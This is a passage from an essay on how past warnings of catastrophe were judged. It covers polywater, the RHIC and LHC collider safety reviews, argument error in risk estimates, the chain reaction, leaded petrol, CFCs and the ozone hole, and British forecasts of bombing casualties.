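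Sceptics argued that if polywater were the most stable form of water, all the water that came into contact with it should already have turned into it. Laboratories were making it from only water vapour and glass or quartz tubes. Quartz is one of the most common minerals on Earth and has been in contact with water for billions of years, yet the oceans are still ordinary water. This was strong evidence against a polywater that formed easily and spread, but weaker evidence against one that existed without spreading. It therefore counted more against Donahoe's warning than against Deryagin's discovery.

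Chemical analysis then ruled out both. At a conference in April 1970, Denis Rousseau, a scientist at Bell Labs, reported that his samples were full of sodium, potassium, chloride and other impurities. When he aimed a laser at one, it burned and turned brown, which water does not do. Lippincott admitted at the same meeting that he was having trouble repeating his results. Rousseau later wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt after a game of handball and found that the sweat's spectrum matched that of polywater. He published this in January 1971, and Deryagin conceded two years later. The microscopic samples had been water contaminated by the people and equipment around them.

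### Strangelets at Brookhaven

Worries about particle colliders are harder to settle, because physicists build these machines to look for things nobody has seen. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but his reply started a new fear. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making something called strangelets, though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible".

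A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged one would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an ordinary nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might absorb them. If it kept growing, it could eventually convert the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

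Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the dangers. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They dismissed black holes because gravity between the colliding particles would be at least 10^22 times too weak. They used the phrase "absurdly small" to describe a number they had calculated. The second danger was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles travelling through space, have already produced about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add only 2 × 10^11, so the committee put the risk at no more than 2 in 10^36.

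For strangelets, the committee relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to have a negative charge, and RHIC to be able to make them. The committee thought each of these conditions unlikely and knew of no plausible reason why the last two might hold. As a further check, it pointed out that the Moon has survived about 10^28 cosmic-ray collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

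Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the argument from the Moon's survival. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive, whereas anything a cosmic ray makes when it hits the stationary Moon moves at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it stopped. The Moon may therefore never have been exposed to the slow strangelets that RHIC could produce. Even without this gap, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk over five years was below about one in a thousand.

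Dar and colleagues looked for a natural version of RHIC and found it in the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets made in these collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars. They would later destroy those stars, which would probably look like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and from this Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that this argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star.

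### Kent's criticism

Kent objected that these limits were much less comforting than the physicists had made them sound. The supernova argument allowed a risk of up to 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years, which corresponds to up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The committee's weakest limit from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to up to 60,000. Kent doubted that politicians would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

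Alvaro de Rújula, one of the three physicists who derived the supernova limit, thought it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. But Laplace recommended the same multiplication, and calling it absurd did not identify an error. Kent also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill fewer than ten people. An equally strict rule for an accident that would kill everyone would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 10^15.

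The physicists had also misread their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, running it that long would probably destroy the Earth. The first version of the committee's report described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and the committee removed such phrases after Kent complained.

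Kent later suggested how that mistake arose. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon would have had almost no chance of surviving. But if RHIC's chance were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe, but only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

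All of these figures are upper limits. Kent stresses that the true risk could well be zero, and would be if current theory is right. The committee always held that theory alone showed RHIC was safe, and it may be right. But the public had wrongly heard that cosmic rays alone offered ample reassurance.

### Black holes at CERN

By the time CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was ready to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its physicists had a better answer. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth and 10^31 across the visible universe. They acknowledged that this comparison could not settle everything, because cosmic rays produce fast particles and the LHC slow ones.

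The main worry this time was black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC cannot make them, but it might if gravity is much stronger at tiny distances, as some theories with extra dimensions of space propose. Physicists expect any black hole the LHC made to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation, so Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

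Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless or don't exist. Neutral ones are the difficult case, because those made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, while a few slow ones from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes.

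What happens next depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was consumed. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago. In one version, a white dwarf with the mass of the Sun would last only a few thousand years, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance is covered by at least one of the arguments. The calculations are cautious because they assume the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

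This is a much stronger case than the one for RHIC. Three arguments would all have to fail before anyone was in danger. The first is that the black holes would evaporate, the second is that they would keep their charge, and the third is that even stable, neutral ones would be harmless.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". But in a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of a chance below 1 in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a number is very hard to justify, no matter how good the physics is.

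### Argument error

The difficulty is that any calculation of a risk may itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that when experts calculate a probability, they give the chance of the event *if their argument is sound*. Argument error is the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

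**P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)**

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The first term covers the case where the experts reasoned correctly, and the second covers the case where they didn't.

If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, there may still be a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Assume that, with such a flaw, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is then 0.999 × one in a billion (almost exactly one in a billion) from the case where the argument holds, plus 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 (one in a million) from the case where it is flawed. That comes to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the report's figure had been 1 in 10^40, the total would still be one in a million.

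This matters only if flaws are reasonably common, and Ord and colleagues collect evidence that they are. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

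These are rough guides to physics, where people may be more careful and have more time to check, but long arguments have more places for errors. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of error, which is more than a million times the yearly risk it was supposed to establish.

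They also distinguish errors in the calculation, in the model and in the theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, which was in the theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside.

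The collider reviews also had flaws. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored an observation selection effect. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek's grounds for ruling out black holes also weakened when string theorists developed new ideas about gravity. Even Kent had to publish a correction in 2015 because he had overstated the committee's weakest limit by a factor of two.

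### How dangerous is a flawed safety argument?

The weakest number in the example is the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this number should be. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not have been the last word.

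They are right to ask for that argument, but much of it already exists. A failed safety argument only returns us to our prior, and most mistakes do not turn a safe machine into a deadly one. For example, after correcting for the flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion, which is lower than the limit from the supernova argument. A strangelet disaster would also require several unlikely things to be true of strange matter, whether or not the supernova argument was mistaken.

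Ord and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the complaint that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument can prove beyond doubt that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They say that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. The adjustment matters when somebody has proposed a mechanism and we have only one argument that it will not cause a disaster.

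The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, both will fail only one time in a million. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when every argument fails, adding the second argument lowers the risk from one in a million to about one in a billion. The separate layers of the LHC argument therefore provide more assurance than greater precision in any one of them would. The layers are not fully independent, though. Ellis and colleagues note that the process that would remove a black hole's charge relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation, so one mistake about quantum theory could affect the first two layers.

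### Castle Bravo

Physicists have made a serious mistake of this kind with a nuclear weapon. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. (*Experiment in Annihilation* cites newspaper reports from that April, which put the expected yield at 4 to 6 megatons and the actual yield at about 14.) Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

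The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb. Ord and colleagues report that these reactions supplied most of the energy. The designers were leading experts in a hard science and knew the stakes, but they were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

An error of that size would have been enough to cancel the narrowest margin in LA-602, where the losses were only about twice the gains. But Castle Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction, so a missing reaction made their answer too low, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller protected their result by calculating a limit. They deliberately exaggerated the reactions they knew about, and the narrow margin applied only at temperatures that no bomb of the time could produce in enough air. They could still have missed a reaction altogether,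 and they mentioned the possibility of some other way for the air to burn.

### Arguments that predict catastrophe

Argument error raises the estimate in all these examples only because the experts had calculated a very low one. Ord and colleagues note that it lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that a catastrophe is 99% likely. If the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and we would otherwise give the catastrophe a 5% chance, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 71%.

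The correction is larger when the danger exists only if the argument is right. A reader of Donahoe's letter in 1969 might have thought polywater 90% likely to destroy life if it was real and spread on contact, but given only a 5% chance to both premises being true. If either was false, polywater posed no danger, so the second term is zero and the probability of destruction is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. That is far below 90%, but still high enough to justify keeping a thimbleful of liquid sealed until someone had analysed it.

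Long arguments for catastrophe lose certainty in the same way as long arguments for safety. If each of an argument's 30 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. Someone who doubts a one-in-a-billion estimate of the risk because experts make mistakes has to doubt a 99% prediction of disaster for the same reason.

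## Warnings that were dismissed and proved right: chain reactions, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking moonshine. By 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air, his colleagues were already working on the bomb. Critics were also wrong to dismiss warnings about leaded petrol and about the damage that gases in spray cans would do to the ozone layer. People who give new warnings often cite these cases, but the critics had different reasons each time, and the warning about petrol never seemed absurd.

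### Moonshine

By 1933 scientists had been talking about atomic energy for thirty years. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the idea to the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, and newspapers predicted the end of manual labour.

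Rutherford replied at a scientific meeting in September 1933, and reports of his words differ. In the London *Times* version, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote a version limited to present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal". The limited statement was true, but the *Times* version was a forecast that proved wrong.

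An American newspaper printed the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told" above a story in which several scientists, including the physicist I. I. Rabi, agreed with Rutherford. Others disagreed, including Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California and thought getting power from atoms was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

A calculation supported Rutherford's view. Splitting a lithium nucleus with a proton releases about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million splits a nucleus. If each proton carries a million electron volts, an experimenter has to put in about six million times as much energy as the reaction releases.

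This calculation was correct for beams of protons, but it didn't cover a reaction that produces its own projectiles. In 1932 James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without being pushed away.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing a London street when he thought of an element that would release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Those two could split two more nuclei, releasing four neutrons, and so on. Eighty doublings give about as many neutrons as atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

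Szilard did not know which element would do this. He suspected beryllium, but only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium, which made beryllium look unstable. He wanted to test all 92 elements and thought £2,000 would pay for it. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck "with such fantastic ideas in England".

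In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction. He realised that such a reaction could cause violent explosions, so he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, having given up on the idea, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium breaks apart when it absorbs a neutron.

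### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard saw at once that fission, the splitting of uranium, might release spare neutrons. He asked Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, that they should keep the possibility secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

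This is Szilard's account, recorded about twenty years later, so the exact words may be wrong. But it shows how badly a listener can misjudge a speaker's estimate from a dismissive phrase. Someone who heard "Nuts!" might have guessed that Fermi put the probability at one in a thousand, a hundredth of the figure he gave.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. The two attitudes can be compatible, since someone can believe a chain reaction is unlikely and still take precautions. At 10 per cent, it was unlikely but well worth checking for.

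Szilard was able to check cheaply whether fission released neutrons. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and placed it with a block of beryllium, which gave off slow neutrons. He and Walter Zinn aimed these at uranium and looked for *fast* neutrons, which could only have come from fission. They found them in a single afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Fermi's group and a team in Paris also detected neutrons. Early measurements gave between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the correct figure is about 2.5. Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942.

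The 10 per cent estimate may still have been reasonable, since events with that probability happen one time in ten. Fermi also took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously enough to set up his own experiment.

The delay of five and a half years between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's experiment may have been fortunate. If Szilard had got his £2,000 in 1934, he might have found fission well before the war, and German physicists would have had longer to use it.

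A careful observer in 1933 could have known that nuclei held enormous energy, that proton beams used more energy than they released, and that nobody had checked whether neutrons could release more neutrons. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that getting nuclear energy with charged particles looked like science fiction, but that if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons, "one is all set". Rutherford himself said in 1936 that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them using little energy.

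The historian John Jenkin has suggested, as Backreaction reports, that Rutherford saw the danger of a terrible weapon and deliberately played it down. There is a little evidence for this, since around 1930 Rutherford told a senior British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. But he had also assured a friend that he slept soundly, so Jenkin's theory remains speculative. If it is right, Rutherford would have said "moonshine" whatever he believed, so the remark was not evidence about atomic energy.

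### Leaded petrol

Lead was already known to be poisonous when Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Sales began in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the exhaust was the greater danger. He warned that lead would build up in city streets so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that even if a company might control lead inside a factory, nobody could control it outdoors.

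A manager at the plant suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters, although he had recently taken time off to recover from lead poisoning. At a government conference in May 1925, Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an apparent "gift of God".

The industry's more serious argument was that exhaust contained very little lead and that no driver or pedestrian was known to have fallen ill from it. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 men and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. The committee added that longer exposure might reveal harm and asked for further studies. The government did not pay for them, and for the next four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded.

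Kehoe argued that lead occurred naturally in the body and was harmless below a certain level. He cited Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and still had lead in their bodies. But the villagers ate from pottery with a lead glaze, so their lead levels were not evidence of how much lead was natural.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had earlier measured the age of the Earth, estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with the most lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, though none of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning. Between 1976 and 1980 the United States greatly reduced its use of leaded petrol, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The European Environment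 Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies".

American regulators began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s, about fifty years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

A careful observer in 1925 could have known that lead accumulates in the body, that cars would spread it wherever people lived, and that a study lasting a few months could not detect the effects of decades of exposure. Nobody could yet have proved that leaded exhaust would harm children's intelligence. Midgley's group had also shown that alcohol prevented knocking, so there was an alternative to lead.

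Henderson's warning did not seem absurd in the sense defined at the start, because informed people thought it plausible enough to appoint a committee. The mistake was to treat the committee's provisional answer as final. The warning belongs in the four-cell table with the true warnings that seemed plausible, so it does not show how often true warnings seem absurd.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

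Midgley also led the work that produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Their mechanism had five steps:

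1. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere and do not wash out in rain, so they last for decades.
2. Air currents slowly carry them up to the stratosphere.
3. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks chlorine atoms off them.
4. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
5. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

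The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end and can react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction stops it, so a small amount of gas could affect the whole planet.

According to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a senior official at DuPont, a major CFC producer, called the science "pure science fiction", and an article in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* implied that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. History of Information's *Rowland & Molina Suggest that CFCs Deplete the Ozone Layer* attributes a longer insult, ending in "utter nonsense", to DuPont's chairman. Both accounts are second-hand, so it is not certain who said what.

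DuPont's official position was milder. In 1975 it ran a full-page advertisement saying that more facts were needed before a valuable industry was "hypothesized out of existence". Industry had also been paying for research on CFCs' environmental effects, as the DuPont chemist Richard Ward described in *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, a status report from the 1970s.

Some doubts came from outside the companies. The New Statesman (2012) recounts that James Lovelock, who had invented the instrument for detecting CFCs in the air, thought Rowland and Molina were too zealous and asked for a "bit of British caution". In 1976 defenders of CFCs suggested that nitrogen compounds might bind the chlorine, and Rowland announced results that weakened his own case before he had checked them properly. Even so, for nearly a decade few university chemistry departments invited him to speak.

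The critics could also point out that nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but this was very weak evidence. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that models predicted a loss of only about 1% per decade. Ozone varies so much naturally that scientists did not expect to detect such a small change for ten years or more, so the measurements of the 1970s would have looked much the same whether or not Rowland and Molina were right.

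In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply every spring. The loss was far greater than any model had predicted, and in a place where nobody had thought to look. The three scientists blamed chlorine, but others suggested air currents or the solar cycle. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds made chlorine much more destructive over Antarctica, and research flights in 1987 provided decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible.

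Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in September 1987, thirteen years after the first paper. The United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but emissions continued, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) predicted thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years.

A careful observer in 1975 could have checked each step of the mechanism separately. Chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and instruments had already found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere. Several groups' estimates of the likely ozone loss agreed to within about a factor of two. This evidence was enough to make the warning probable, though not to predict a hole over Antarctica.

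### The satellite readings

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. According to a popular story, NASA missed the hole because its computers threw out the low readings as impossible, and its scientists found them only after Farman's paper appeared. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt had often told this story, but when he looked for a reference he found that it was "mostly true, but not quite" (*What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, 2017).

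The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had already tried to trace the story to its source. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed a letter from Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters explained that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors but did not delete them. (One Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) The satellite made about 50 million measurements a year, some were bound to be faulty, and nobody had reliably measured ozone that low. McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague who had answered a television interviewer's question incorrectly.

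NASA's team processed the readings for October 1983 in mid-1984 and noticed a sudden increase in flags. They first suspected the instrument, so they compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. But the station's figure was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

NASA's scientists reasonably doubted the satellite because of this comparison. Suppose they had thought the low readings equally likely to be real or false. If a trusted station reports normal ozone 95% of the time when ozone is normal, and only 5% of the time when it is very low, a normal report from that station should have lowered the probability that the hole was real from 50% to 5%.

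In October 1984 new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite measurements. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman's paper came out before the conference. Bhartia and McPeters worked on the project and have an interest in defending it, but the conference summary supports their account.

Farman gave a less charitable account in an interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. He said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data while nobody looked at it, but also that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985 and had not deleted them. He and the NASA scientists therefore disagreed about how closely anyone was watching, but agreed that the computer had not destroyed the evidence.

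NASA had built past experience into its software, as the popular version says. The program estimated ozone by comparing each reading with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. The profiles came from an atmosphere without an ozone hole, so the program could not reliably handle much lower values. A rule that rejects unusual readings does little harm if somebody investigates when the number of rejections jumps.

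Poor communication also slowed the discovery. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments. Shigeru Chubachi reported very low ozone at a Japanese station in 1984, and few people noticed. The confusion over the satellite data delayed the discovery by less than a year, and Schmidt thinks that another group would soon have found the hole if Farman had not.

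### Why the dismissals failed

Lack of precedent misled some very good physicists. Rutherford told his friend that if people could release atomic energy, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1939 Otto Frisch, who had just helped to explain fission, at first rejected a chain reaction because uranium deposits had not blown up. The same kind of argument worked well against polywater, since water and quartz have been in contact for billions of years without producing it. It failed for uranium because the planet's survival is evidence only about conditions that have already occurred on it, and a bomb needs one rare form of uranium at a concentration not found in nature. A chain reaction did start by itself in a uranium deposit in Gabon about two billion years ago, but it ran without an explosion.

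Critics were also too confident when they dismissed a technology because nobody knew how to make it work. The lack of a known method is fair evidence that something will not happen next year, but much weaker evidence that it will never happen. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said of using nuclear energy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become." He was right about the methods known at the time, but Hahn and Strassmann made them irrelevant less than three years later when they split uranium.

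Some of the dismissals did rest on calculations. Rutherford's was one. Another was by the American physicist Robert Millikan, who used good measurements to argue that less than 1% of matter consists of elements that release energy when they split. He concluded that people could not do any "titanic physical damage". But he had ignored fusion, and even 1% of the Earth's crust is an enormous amount of material. When Robert Oppenheimer first heard about fission, he "proved" that it was impossible, then changed his mind within hours of seeing the experiment.

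Each of these calculations covered only the routes to a nuclear reaction that its author had thought of. The later report on igniting the atmosphere was stronger because it used deliberately exaggerated values for every unknown reaction rate, which made ignition look more likely. The people who called the ozone warning science fiction had a weaker case than Rutherford, since the published calculations supported the warning.

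Criticism is less informative when the critic has a commercial interest, though it may still be right. DuPont had reason to ask for more facts whether or not CFCs were dangerous. Lovelock's doubts deserved more weight, and so did Rowland's in 1976, because Rowland was arguing against his own theory.

These cases cannot show how often people who dismiss warnings turn out to be wrong, because people remember the cases for that outcome. The European Environment Agency's case studies have the same limitation. The agency found that misplaced certainty about safety had delayed action in most of its 2001 case studies, but its 2013 report acknowledges that most of the cases in its two volumes are missed warnings. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, "moonshine" would have been a sound judgment, and people would have had no reason to quote it or remember Szilard's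 patent.

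## Warnings that failed, were acted on, or are still unsettled

When a predicted disaster hasn't happened, the warning may have been wrong, people may have acted on it in time, or it may not have been tested yet. These cases are easy to confuse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an opinion essay that treats fear of AI as the latest in a long series of failed prophecies, counts industrial pollution among them. Yet the essay also explains that most wealthy countries made factories clean up their waste in the 1970s. If those rules are why the rivers are clean again, the warnings about pollution, like the warning about the ozone layer, were not false alarms.

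### Bombers and the end of civilisation

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, who had already been prime minister twice, told the British public that "the bomber will always get through" (*A Fear for the Future*, speech to the House of Commons, Baldwin 1932). He argued from a rough calculation that, with bombers flying at 20,000 feet or higher, the defenders of a large town would have to search up to hundreds of cubic miles of sky, often full of cloud. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster, and he expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation.

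Holman (2009), in *The Next War in the Air*, traces the idea of a "knock-out blow", an air attack that would drive Britain out of a war within days or weeks. Few informed people found this idea absurd, and by the 1930s it was almost an orthodoxy among pacifists and militarists alike. According to *Strategy Without Slide-Rule*, almost all the members of parliament who debated the air force's budget between 1919 and 1931 accepted it. J. M. Spaight, a writer on air power, partly disagreed. He thought bombers could destroy cities, but that this might stiffen people's morale.

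The government's forecasts of air-raid casualties were based on very little data. In *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, Richard Titmuss explains that in 1924 the Air Staff looked at the German raids of 1917–18 and assumed fifty casualties for each ton of bombs. Whenever the Air Staff raised its estimate of how much Germany could drop, officials multiplied by fifty again. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from. The next year, one department raised it to 72 after reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month.

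Titmuss compares the forecasts with the results in a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Forecast before the war | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs on large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Bombs on London | nearly 10,000 tons in the first two weeks | less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |

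The sixty-day forecast of 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured implies about 36,000 tons of bombs, at fifty casualties a ton. Germany eventually dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, nearly twice as much, but these bombs caused only 295,000 casualties. The London police had wanted 17,000 troops to control mass panic, which did not happen. However, planners underestimated how many people would lose their homes. An average ton on a large city left about 115 people homeless, and the authorities had hardly prepared for them.

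Britain had acted on the warning, which may have prevented some of the predicted deaths. Titmuss partly credits the government's protective measures and notes that casualty rates fell steeply even a few miles from the centre of London, which shows how much evacuation could achieve. Germany also waited a year before beginning mass raids on London. But Titmuss thinks the planners had accepted weak evidence too readily and overestimated German air power.

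Precautions in Britain cannot explain why European civilisation survived the bombing. Allied bombers dropped many times the tonnage on Germany that fell on Britain, yet the German government and most factories kept working until invading armies arrived. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 European civilians over the whole war. British planners had expected that many deaths in Britain alone in two months.

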